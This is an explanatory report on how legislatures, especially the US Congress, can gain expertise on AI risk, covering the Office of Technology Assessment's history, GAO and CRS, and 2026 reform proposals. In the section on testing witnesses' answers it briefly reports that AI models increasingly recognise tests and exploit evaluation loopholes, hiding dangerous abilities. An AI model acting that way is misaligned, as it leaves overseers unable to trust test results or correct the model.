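# Building AI Risk Expertise in Legislatures and Opposition Parties

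## What does a legislature need to know about AI risk?

Legislative expertise on AI is the technical knowledge that lawmakers, their staff and their parties can draw on when they judge AI policy. Some legislatures run their own science offices, but most rely on general staff, visiting specialists and lobbyists, and have far fewer technical people than the ministries and companies whose work they examine. Legislatures had this problem before AI became a major policy issue. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies for lawmakers, and closed it in 1995.

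AI has made the shortage more pressing. More than 60 national parliaments have acted on AI through inquiries, new committees or training for members, according to Digital Watch's *IPU webinar explores parliamentary action on AI*, on the work of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world association of parliaments. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that Congress returned from its summer recess to urgent warnings that AI could slip out of control, but members could not agree whether to step in.

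### What lawmakers and oppositions do

Legislatures pass laws, oversee the executive and approve public spending, and AI now comes up in all three. In June 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft law of almost 270 pages on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, published by the AI news site Transformer, uses that draft to show how much Congress now has to judge. Legislatures also hold officials to account for their decisions about AI. The Trump administration has recently restricted or delayed the release of some leading models on national-security grounds, as Brennen (2026) notes in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, and a committee cannot tell whether that was right without some understanding of what the models can do. Finally,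 legislatures approve the budgets of regulators and of testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

An opposition party, which has seats in the legislature but no place in government, shares this work. It also criticises what ministers propose, tries to amend it, and offers voters an alternative that it may have to carry out after the next election. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the party that does not hold the White House, or the minority party in a chamber.

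How much a legislature must do unaided depends on the constitution. Under the American separation of powers, the president's departments advise Congress and sometimes send it draft text, but members and their staff control the wording. State legislatures work in much the same way with their governors. In parliamentary systems such as the UK's, Germany's or Canada's, civil servants in ministers' departments write most of the bills that pass, and members who are not ministers mainly question and amend them. The European Parliament also mostly amends, since the European Commission writes the proposals. Kevin Kosar, a scholar of Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, drew the same contrast for Transformer, saying that the US system leaves writing the rules for leading-edge science to people who are not usually close to it.

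A congressional committee needs someone who can write a definition of "frontier developer" that will withstand a court challenge. A British backbencher more often needs to find the weak clause in someone else's definition in the weeks before a vote. A parliamentary opposition has a harder task, because it must find flaws in the government's bill and also write its own policy, without the civil servants who would draft it if the party were in government. An American minority party still has committee staff, but it loses federal departments' help when the president is from the other party.

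### The kinds of AI risk

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest international survey of the dangers of AI. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Lawmakers do better to separate malfunctions that make a product unreliable from those that make it uncontrollable, because the two call for different laws.

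Misuse is intentional harm, as when a fraudster uses AI to imitate a relative's voice or an attacker uses it to break into a hospital's network. Accidents happen when a system fails at its job, for instance by giving a patient confident but wrong advice. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Social harm comes from wide use rather than a single failure, and includes people losing jobs and getting out of the habit of deciding things for themselves.

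The evidence on these risks is uneven. A committee can call fraud victims as witnesses, but a lasting loss of control would be new, so lawmakers have to judge that risk from test results, near misses and argument. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which a legislature that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Their survey leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered and which account for much of the mail any legislature receives about AI.

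### Three levels of expertise

Knowing which questions to ask is the least demanding level. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer that people come to him because their boss wants "to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. A few facts can help a lot at that point. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and that most such efforts are voluntary. A member who knows this can ask a company's witness what the framework obliges the company to do when a model turns out to be dangerous, and who could enforce it.

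Testing a witness's answer takes more knowledge than asking the question. Suppose a witness says that a model passed its safety tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. An adviser who knows this will ask whether anybody checked if the model recognised the test, who ran the tests and how long the testers had, rather than just recording that the model passed.

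The hardest thing for a legislature to learn is how to draft a workable rule. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, in December 2025 on condition that it would be amended. The amendment came in March 2026 and narrowed "large frontier developer" to companies with revenue above $500 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). That threshold determines which companies the law covers. Revenue is easy to verify, but the threshold excludes a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on the computing power used in training might include that company, but it would become outdated faster as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power. Illinois has since added yearly third-party audits, which raise even harder questions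 about who counts as independent, what the auditor may see, and what happens after a bad result.

Lawmakers disagree about whether they need to use AI themselves in order to regulate it. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026), more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they never or rarely use it. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer on AI". Senate rules bar senators from using all but the most basic AI tools at work, according to KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026). Senator Jim Banks thinks experience with AI helps, but a spokesperson for Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said nobody has to take heroin to know it needs regulating.

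Pallone's comparison works for deciding whether to regulate, but less well for deciding how. A law can simply ban heroin, while a law on frontier models has to specify what developers must test for and what they must do with the results. Chatting with an AI system every day would not teach a member how to write such a law, though it would make them harder to fool about what the systems can do. The interviews were also not a representative survey of Congress, and Otterbein and colleagues found some enthusiasts, including Representative Don Beyer, who went back to university late in life to study machine learning.

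### Why AI is harder than most subjects

Legislatures have long regulated things that few of their members understood, such as medicines and aircraft. Drug companies run their own trials, but a regulator sees the data before a drug goes on sale. With AI, most of the evidence stays inside the companies. In 2025, several of them decided on their own to release models with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Much of the evidence about hackers who use AI also comes from the companies' own security analyses. California and New York now require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to regulators, so the legislatures that passed those laws have to ask the executive branch what was reported.

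The technology also changes within months. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some coding jobs that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. By December agents were often finishing jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A committee that took evidence in the winter and reported in the autumn would have described out-of-date capabilities. Illinois will not require its audits until 2028 (Engine, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026), and they will apply to models that nobody has built yet.

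Legislators also need to know who employs the people able to explain AI risk. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia offer salaries and shares that no legislature can match, so many of the best-informed witnesses work for a company with a stake in what legislators decide. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of experts on computer chips and a large commercial interest in the rules on chip sales.

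One firm develops an AI model, another puts it into a product, and a third supplies data. A bill has to make one of them responsible. For that reason, the American Enterprise Institute article *More than 1000 AI Bills Later* compares AI to a blurry moving target for legislators.

### How many bills

Legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 AI bills in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Transformer. The National Conference of State Legislatures put the number at more than 1,300, according to Disruptive Competition Project's *Halfway Through 2026* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, gives fewer than 200 for 2023, over 600 for 2024 and 1,200 for 2025.

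These totals are rough. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) noted in January that only 46 state legislatures were due to meet in 2026, so a count that reaches 48 states cannot come from that year's regular sessions alone. Some introduced bills also never get serious consideration. Brennen counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026.

The subjects of the bills matter as much as their number. Fourteen of the new laws concern companion chatbots, at least six restrict how health insurers use AI, and only a few states, including California, New York and Illinois, have legislated on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The added work has therefore gone to people who never expected to work on AI. Colorado's Legislative Council Staff found that state bills on AI and health rose from 15 in 2023 to 168 in 2025 (*State Legislative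 Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)*, 2026). The staff who handle those bills are usually health specialists. Congress also has dozens of AI bills across its two chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

### Three tests of advice

Research on environmental policy may help explain why good advice often goes unused. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) compared how scientific knowledge reached decision makers in four fields: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. The researchers published their conclusions in a journal as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argue that information changes decisions when its users judge it to be all three of salient, credible and legitimate.

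Salience means relevance to a choice the user faces, at the time of the choice. Credibility means the user believes that the facts and reasoning meet scientific standards. Legitimacy means the process is fair, including who took part, whose concerns counted and who had a say in the questions. Each has a threshold, and doing well on two does not make up for falling short on the third.

One of their cases illustrates all three. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose the questions for a computer model of the aquifer beneath their land, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Government and university scientists built the model and put it through peer review, and a local official who answered to both sides carried messages between them. Several water districts in Texas also wanted to limit pumping but had no close ties to the scientists, and by the late 1990s they had nothing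 to convince their own farmers with.

Relevance, credibility and fairness often conflict. If lawmakers help choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them but may look political. If experts exclude politicians, their work looks more independent but may not address the decision lawmakers face. Including more interests makes the process fairer but can make the question too vague to help anyone. Cash and colleagues wrote in 2003 that "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others", a line Erica Goldman quotes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). The conflict is not inevitable, since in Nebraska the farmers' involvement made the model both more relevant and more trusted, but Cash and colleagues admit that they found no formula for balancing the three.

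Advice on AI can be credible, relevant or legitimate without being all three. A company's engineer may give relevant and technically excellent advice, and an opposition member may still discount it because of who pays the engineer. The safety survey by Bengio and colleagues has credibility and a fair claim to legitimacy because its panel is large and international, but it makes no policy recommendations, so it is less useful to a committee with an amendment due within days.

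The three tests are an imperfect guide for legislatures because they come from work on farms and fisheries. In a parliament, half the audience may want the advice to fail. The tests also measure what users think of advice, and most lawmakers cannot check a technical claim, so they judge it by the reputation of the person or body that makes it. Advice can therefore pass all three tests and still be wrong, so its accuracy needs to be checked separately from its influence.

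### Where the advice comes from

*Building a 21st Century Congress*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, drew on the views of more than 140 people, including former members, staff, scientists and lobbyists. It concluded that Congress is among the most advised bodies in the world but has too few people to absorb the advice. Staff valued material that was short, timely and written for them. They went to committee staff to weigh technical claims, and to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers questions from members and their offices, for quick summaries and the history of past bills. They relied on fellows, who are specialists on temporary placements, to translate technical material and to say when an idea would not work.

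The table also includes the science offices: the science team of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency; the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST); and TAB, the Bundestag's technology assessment office. The speeds are typical, but they vary a good deal with the request.

| Channel | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
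| Committee and members' staff | The legislature | The member or the committee's leaders | Hours to days |
| Research service (CRS) | The legislature | Any member or office | Days to weeks |
| Science office (GAO's science team, POST, TAB) | The legislature | Committees, or the office with its board | Weeks for a short brief, a year or more for a full study |
| Fellows | Often foundations, sometimes with industry money | The office that hosts the fellow | Hours to days, until the placement ends |
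| Hearings and written evidence | The legislature; witnesses or their employers bear their own time | The committee | Weeks to months |
| Briefings by campaigners and companies | The campaigner or company | Usually the campaigner or company | Days, often unrequested |
| Party think tanks | Donors, the party, in some countries the state | The party or the think tank | Weeks to months |

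## How did the US Office of Technology Assessment work, and why did it close?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) opened in 1974, two years after the law that created it, and closed in September 1995. Some of its supporters blame a political grudge, while others think it closed because too few members of Congress used it. *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) suggests reviving the office for the age of AI, and five House members are leading an effort to create a successor (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

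### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s the federal research budget was growing fast, and members of Congress had few staff who could judge whether the programmes made sense. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, also wanted early warning of the harmful side effects of new technology, especially on the environment. Critics in industry suspected the idea was a cover for regulation and called it "technology harassment".

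Most members cared more about independence from the president. In *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, a history of the office's origins, Kunkle (1995) doubts that the bill would have passed without the argument for independence. The original bill gave the office a mixed board of four members of Congress and four members of the public whom the president would appoint. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president could control a majority. The House accepted his amendment to fill the board with members of Congress, then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, with Republicans almost evenly divided. After negotiations with the Senate, the board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers.

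The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 required federal departments to give OTA the information it asked for. It also let OTA's board subpoena witnesses and documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, though OTA apparently never used that power.

### How an assessment worked

An assessment usually began with conversations between OTA and a committee's staff, and then the committee's chair sent a formal request. The chair could ask on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board and director could also start a study, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. OTA also required the senior minority member's agreement, so that a request did not come from one party alone (Keiper 2005, *Science and Congress*).

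OTA's staff then checked whether they had the resources and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. They often had more requests than they could handle, so the directors consulted other committees about priorities. They put a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead and approved the spending. Blair (1994) reported in *Technology Assessment* that the board met about every six weeks and seldom divided along party lines. Blair was one of OTA's assistant directors and had an interest in presenting the board well.

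Next, OTA assembled an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome, deliberately choosing people who disagreed. The panel for a 1993 study of drug companies' research costs included economists, activists and company officials. A panel met two or three times to comment on the plan and the drafts. According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, OTA did not ask the panel to reach agreement and took responsibility for the report. Blair reasoned that Congress would probably not have asked for a study if a consensus had been available.

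A small team under a project director did the research, using contractors for particular analyses and workshops to bring in more specialists. The law barred OTA from running laboratories, so its staff mainly gathered and judged other people's findings. Outside reviewers, sometimes as many as a hundred, then read the draft. Once the director had approved the text, the board voted on its release.

That vote certified that OTA had followed its procedure and consulted the relevant interests, not that the board agreed with the contents. One board member voted to release a report on the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its policy options. Blair thought this showed the system working, since the member could defend his constituents without suppressing the report.

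The published report set out policy options and the likely consequences of each, and seldom recommended one. The drug study took no side in the dispute over prices, but it found that government laboratories had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in drug discovery. Some members of Congress wanted more direction. Keiper recounts that one leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" instead of a list.

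A full OTA assessment took 18 to 24 months and had direct costs of about $500,000, plus overheads that were often substantial. OTA had at most 143 permanent staff, and temporary specialists brought the total to about 200. More than half of its researchers had doctorates. Its annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995 (about $33 million in 2019 prices). It produced about 750 publications in total, including full assessments, background papers, technical memoranda and workshop proceedings.

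Few members of Congress had time to read a book-length report, so OTA also gave briefings, testified at hearings and wrote one-page summaries.

OTA's influence on legislation is hard to trace, partly because it sometimes persuaded Congress to do nothing. The polygraph is one of the clearer cases. In 1983 a committee asked OTA to examine polygraphs, and OTA reviewed the existing research and found no scientific support for using them to screen employees for security. Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs in 1988, and Keiper credits the report with a large part in that law.

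### The crisis of 1977

OTA nearly failed in its first five years. Daddario, who had left Congress, became its first director, and the board ran the office much like a congressional committee. Senator Edward Kennedy, the Massachusetts Democrat who first chaired the board, proposed OTA's first study, which was meant to settle a dispute about generic drugs before his health subcommittee. The board approved it without waiting for OTA's advisory council of outside experts to meet. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, soon resigned, complaining that OTA had neglected the long-term effects of technology.

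Board members also placed their own aides on OTA's staff. Kennedy drew most of the criticism, but most of the senators on the board had done the same, according to *O.T.A. Caught in Partisan Crossfire* (Norman, 1977).

Daddario resigned in May 1977. Within days William Safire, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, alleged that Kennedy had forced him out to install a Kennedy aide. Marjorie Holt, the board's Republican vice chair and the source of Safire's story, then resigned too, saying that Kennedy and his allies dominated the board. A second Republican left a week later, citing lack of time. That July, congressional negotiators cut OTA's budget request by about $1.6 million, to just over $7 million, and ordered the office to reduce its staff.

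The evidence that Kennedy forced Daddario out is weak. Daddario had long said that he would stay only until the office was running. He repeated this in his resignation letter, which the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* quotes, and years later he still denied that Kennedy had pushed him out. Holt's complaint about the board was better supported, since Norman found that Kennedy usually got his way there. Senators' aides also worked inside the office, which gave outsiders good reason to wonder whose views a study represented.

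Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware with a doctorate in chemistry, took over OTA and insisted on controlling his own staff. A senator threatened to halve OTA's budget if Peterson removed the board members' aides. Peterson replied that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation, and removed the aides.

Peterson then drew up a list of priorities for study after consulting more than 5,000 outsiders. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican on the board, objected strongly to a proposed study of population growth. Peterson left in early 1979. Kunkle attributes Peterson's short tenure to his wish for greater autonomy from Congress. Peterson's deputy thought his strong environmentalism had also interfered with objective analysis.

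### Gibbons and the strategy of neutrality

John Gibbons, a physicist, became director in 1979, when many insiders thought OTA was on its last chance. He kept Peterson's independent staff but gave up the ambition to set the agenda. He surveyed committees every year about their needs, stopped the cost overruns and tried to stay out of partisan fights.

OTA's worst quarrel came in 1984, when the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper that doubted President Reagan's planned missile defences would work. OTA refused. A single contractor had written the paper without the usual advisory panel, which was OTA's main safeguard. Proper procedure might not have prevented the quarrel, though, because two fuller reports on the subject also angered Republicans.

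OTA's reputation still improved. The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a conservative critique from 1984, accused OTA's staff of political bias over missile defence but praised its quality controls. *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* (Reppert, 1988), an Associated Press report, said that OTA had largely overcome conservatives' suspicions. A 1991 study by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, and credited this largely to "its efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues" (quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*, 2019).

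In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that experts' behaviour depends on the institution they serve. A president's adviser has one boss and gains by helping that boss win, whereas an agency of Congress has many bosses in two parties and two chambers, any of whom may control its budget after the next election. Neutrality was therefore a survival strategy for OTA as well as a professional ideal, because taking sides would have alienated somebody it depended on. The events of 1977 fit this theory well, since OTA lost board members and money as soon as it appeared to be working for one senator.

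OTA's neutrality protected it from enemies but did not give it committed defenders. Bimber also observed that OTA had a less formal place in policymaking than Congress's other support agencies, including GAO and CRS. The Congressional Budget Office, for instance, estimates what bills will cost, but Congress could pass a bill without consulting OTA.

### The closure

Gibbons left in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser. That year a few conservative Republicans tried and failed to end OTA's funding. Board members had warned Gibbons's successor, Roger Herdman, that money would be tighter, so he cut the number of managers and tried to speed up the reports. In November 1994, the Republicans won both chambers for the first time in 40 years, on a programme that included cuts to Congress's own spending.

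Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, said that OTA duplicated work at CRS and GAO, though he also called its service "invaluable". Amo Houghton, a Republican who had served on OTA's board, tried to save part of it by moving it into CRS. His plan would have cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The House voted to transfer OTA's functions to CRS, but the Senate Appropriations Committee opposed the merger because it thought this would harm CRS. Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that House and Senate negotiators agreed on 27 July 1995 to abolish the office.

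OTA shut on 29 September. Congress removed its money but never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law.

### Why it closed

OTA cost about 1% of Congress's budget, so closing it saved little money. Keiper argues that the new Republican majority wanted to prove it was serious about cuts by closing a whole agency. If so, the gesture went badly, because Bimber found that the press tended to portray the closure as short-sighted or as the loss of a minor perk. This motive would explain why the Republicans wanted to close an agency, but not why they chose OTA.

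One argument for closing OTA was that its reports were slow. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, later said that OTA's work too often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Former staff replied that they studied slow-moving problems, which one of them compared to termites in the basement, and that Congress kept returning to these subjects. The complaint was fair for some reports, but it was probably not the deciding reason for the closure. The National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory bodies, often took even longer, yet Congress asked them for more studies after OTA closed, at least for a while.

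Republicans' resentment of OTA's findings is harder to assess, because few admitted it. Keiper reports that many leading Republicans remembered the missile defence reports and the Kennedy years, and privately considered OTA too liberal to keep paying for. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so the House committee chairs who requested its studies were always Democrats, which encouraged that view. But resentment cannot have motivated the many new Republican members who barely knew OTA existed, and several Republicans, including Houghton, fought to keep it.

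Erica Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, attributes the closure to lack of demand. In her view, OTA met two of the three tests of useful advice, credibility and legitimacy, but never the third, salience, because too few members used it. The 1972 design contributed to this. Supporters of the law had argued that only committees should request studies, since the studies would be large, so most members never had a reason to contact the office.

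Goldman's account needs some qualification. OTA's work did matter to committee chairs, since it received more requests than it could meet and its polygraph report helped shape a law. But there were few chairs, and the 1994 election replaced every Democratic one with a Republican. If leading Republicans thought OTA was biased, its legitimacy was also less secure than Goldman suggests.

Critics who blame OTA's closure on Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker of the House in January 1995, reject the idea that it failed on its merits. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) attributes the closure to "a political grudge". *Gingrich Said To Be Pro-Science but Anti-Expertise* (Mika, 2012) gathers similar views. Bruce Bartlett, a former Reagan adviser, wrote that Gingrich dismantled the institutions whose experts could recognise his bad ideas. Lorelei Kelly thought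 he had made Congress "dumb" on purpose. These critics have a good point about the wider pattern, because low demand for OTA cannot explain why the same leadership slashed committee budgets when members of Congress relied on committee staff every day.

Gingrich argued that OTA was an unnecessary middleman and that members should talk to scientists directly. Keiper answers persuasively that a member who calls one or two experts cannot judge between them, and needs somebody to compare many views, translate them and screen out the cranks.

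Gingrich's House also weakened OTA by leaving it with only the Senate half of its board during its final budget fight. The 1972 Act made the Speaker responsible for appointing the board's six House members, but the House never formally appointed any in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Republican Policy Committee also wanted to abolish the office, and conservatives had tried to defund it two years before Gingrich became Speaker.

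The Republican leadership chose to close OTA, and critics are right to hold the leadership responsible. Lack of demand best explains why the decision met so little resistance. Most of the members who voted on OTA had never been able to ask it for anything. CRS and GAO survived the same cuts, and members of both parties would have noticed at once if CRS had stopped answering their questions.

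## What technical advice does Congress have now, and what would a new office add?

Members of Congress now get most of their in-house technical advice from GAO and CRS, which both survived the 1995 cuts. In 2019 GAO, which had already written some technology assessments, set up a dedicated team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA). CRS answers far more questions than GAO, and usually faster, but it is wary of giving opinions.

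### GAO's science team

STAA's main product is the technology assessment, a long report on how a technology works, how it may affect society and what Congress could do about it. The team also writes two-page explainers, audits federal research programmes and gives informal consultations. By March 2025 it had published 32 assessments and 53 explainers, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Like OTA, it relies on outside experts. GAO (2022) reported that 280 had contributed to 19 of its assessments, an average of about 15 per assessment.

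Accounts of the size of GAO's STAA team differ because they quote different years. GAO counted 49 staff in 2019 and 129 in July 2022, and advocates still often cite the 2022 figure. GAO later projected 175 for 2025, but its budget has been flat since 2024 and the agency has shrunk, so the team may never have reached that size. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, told senators that even the budget increase she requested would leave the agency with a tenth fewer staff than in 2024.

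STAA's AI assessments cover drug development, medical diagnosis, natural hazard forecasting, and generative AI (systems that produce text or images). Its 2025 assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects found that companies generally did not report how much energy and water their models used. GAO could not reach firm conclusions about dangers such as unsafe systems and loss of privacy, partly because developers did not share key technical information. None of the titles on Williams Brown's list concerns loss of control or the testing of frontier models.

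A full GAO study usually begins when a committee's chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) requests it, or when Congress orders it in a law or committee report, which GAO calls a mandate. This gives the minority more access than it had at OTA, since a ranking member can approach GAO without the chair. But according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*, the agency receives about 627 requests and mandates a year on all subjects, and they take up at least 95% of its resources. A technology assessment commonly takes a year or more.

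Ordinary members can ask for informal help, such as a briefing or comments on a draft bill. STAA gave just over 90 technical consultations in 2024, or about one for every six members of Congress. GAO as a whole reported more than 1,100 cases of quick help in fiscal year 2024 but only about 640 in 2025. It had counted 560 by the middle of that year, so either requests fell sharply in the second half or GAO changed what it counts.

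### The Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) began in 1914 as a reference service, and Congress gave it its present role as a policy research service in 1970. Any congressional office can ask it a question without a chair's approval, and CRS keeps the request confidential. According to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, CRS gave 75,000 tailored responses in fiscal year 2024 and wrote 2,500 confidential memos and about 1,000 new reports. Its budget for 2026 is $136.1 million.

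How quickly CRS answers depends largely on the member's deadline. CRS's director, Karen Donfried, explained at a hearing that if a staffer wants a fully cited memo sooner than CRS can write one, an analyst may phone to ask what the member most urgently needs to know and send that instead (Committee on House Administration, *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*).

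CRS is better at explaining a dispute than at settling it. First Branch Forecast, a newsletter that campaigns for a stronger Congress, attributes this to fear of offending members after the cuts of the 1990s. A 2004 memorandum told CRS staff to be neutral when speaking in public. Kevin Kosar, who worked there, recalled that for a time analysts could not end a report with a section called "conclusion". In 2012 CRS withdrew a report on tax policy after some members disliked its findings, but later reissued it with the conclusions intact. Most of these examples are more than ten years old, and CRS has had a new director since 2024. First Branch Forecast admits it is hard to tell how well the service works now.

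### CRS's test of AI summaries

CRS has a backlog of thousands of bills to summarise, and it tried using AI to reduce it. On 25 June 2026 Donfried told the House Administration Committee that CRS had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). The standards cover coherence, relevance and objectivity as well as accuracy, so a summary with no factual mistakes could still fail.

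The test is weak evidence about what AI can do now. Over two years, some of the six models must have gone out of date, and a single pass rate for all of them hides any improvement. Wilson, of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, criticised the standard in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, arguing that "100 percent accuracy or nothing" is a test no AI system can pass. CRS can reasonably reply that members rely on its summaries because they do not have to check them. But a fair comparison would also count the bills that have no summary.

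Donfried asked for an extra $1.6 million a year for five data scientists and developers and a confidential model that CRS could train on legislative data. The Library of Congress, which houses CRS, separately requested $5.4 million for an AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). CRS is also considering narrower uses of AI, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the floor so that analysts can summarise those first. It plans to test five commercial AI tools in fiscal year 2027.

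### The threat to GAO

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to GAO, according to *OTA*, from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which campaigns to bring OTA back. The group's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office* (Duffany, 2025) reported that an estimated 2,200 jobs were at risk and that GAO officials feared technology assessment would disappear altogether.

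The cut did not become law. After a government shutdown, Congress gave GAO $811.9 million for 2026, the same as the year before (Congressional Research Service, *Legislative Branch*, 2026). But in May 2026 the House committee approved a new cut of 24.6% for 2027. It voted 33 to 27 to reject an amendment that would have given GAO more money. The Senate committee had not approved its own bill by 30 July.

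The House bill would also stop GAO from suing the executive branch for withholding money Congress has approved, unless both chambers agree first. This suggests the dispute is mainly about GAO's oversight of the administration's spending. STAA would still be hurt, because it shares a budget with the auditors.

### Three proposals from 2026

The most ambitious proposal would revive OTA as a Congressional Office of Technology. Five House members, one of them a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 10946 on 29 October. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. The bill does not specify funding,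 though supporters most recently asked for $6 million. Earlier versions did not advance, and this one will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Sean Casten, one of the sponsors, made a good case for such an office in the statement from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer. He said he could judge energy technologies but lacked the same expertise in cybersecurity or genetic engineering. Electing more scientists would not solve that problem, since each knows only a few fields.

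The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, has drafted a different plan, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026). It would create a science and technology adviser for Congress, drawn from CRS or STAA, with a deputy from the other. Any member could ask for a briefing or an assessment. The office would hold monthly briefings, lend its staff to committees and help them recruit specialists. Federal agencies would have to give it information on request unless a law forbade it. The draft sets no deadline for answers and no budget.

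The Tech CONNECT draft's weakness is that it would give majority parties control over the adviser. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who normally belong to their chambers' majority parties, would choose the adviser. Two committees would supply the list of candidates, but majorities run those as well. Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by its own resolution. OTA's board was half Republican and half Democratic, which gave the minority a share in running the office, but the draft has no similar arrangement.

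Wilson's proposal, the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH), is narrower. It would spend $1 million on six people who would train House members and their staff to use approved AI tools. Wilson says staff at her training sessions feel behind and are unsure what the rules allow. C-TECH could help them read long bills faster and be more alert to AI's mistakes, but it would not judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

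### Expand GAO or build a new office?

In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration studied the question and recommended strengthening GAO and CRS. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* similarly proposed adding about 100 staff to STAA to build lasting links between experts and ordinary members. The argument for this approach is that STAA already has scientists, methods and good relations with committees, which a new office would need years to build. STAA can also draw on GAO colleagues who already audit the agencies that buy and test AI.

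Supporters of a new office can reply that GAO is mainly an auditor and that requests and mandates leave it little room for other work. A House Science Committee statement from the 2019–20 Congress called GAO "still far from filling the gap" that OTA left, though STAA has grown a lot since then. The attempts to cut GAO also show the risk of putting all of Congress's scientists in an agency with powerful opponents. But a small separate office is no safer, as Congress showed by abolishing OTA.

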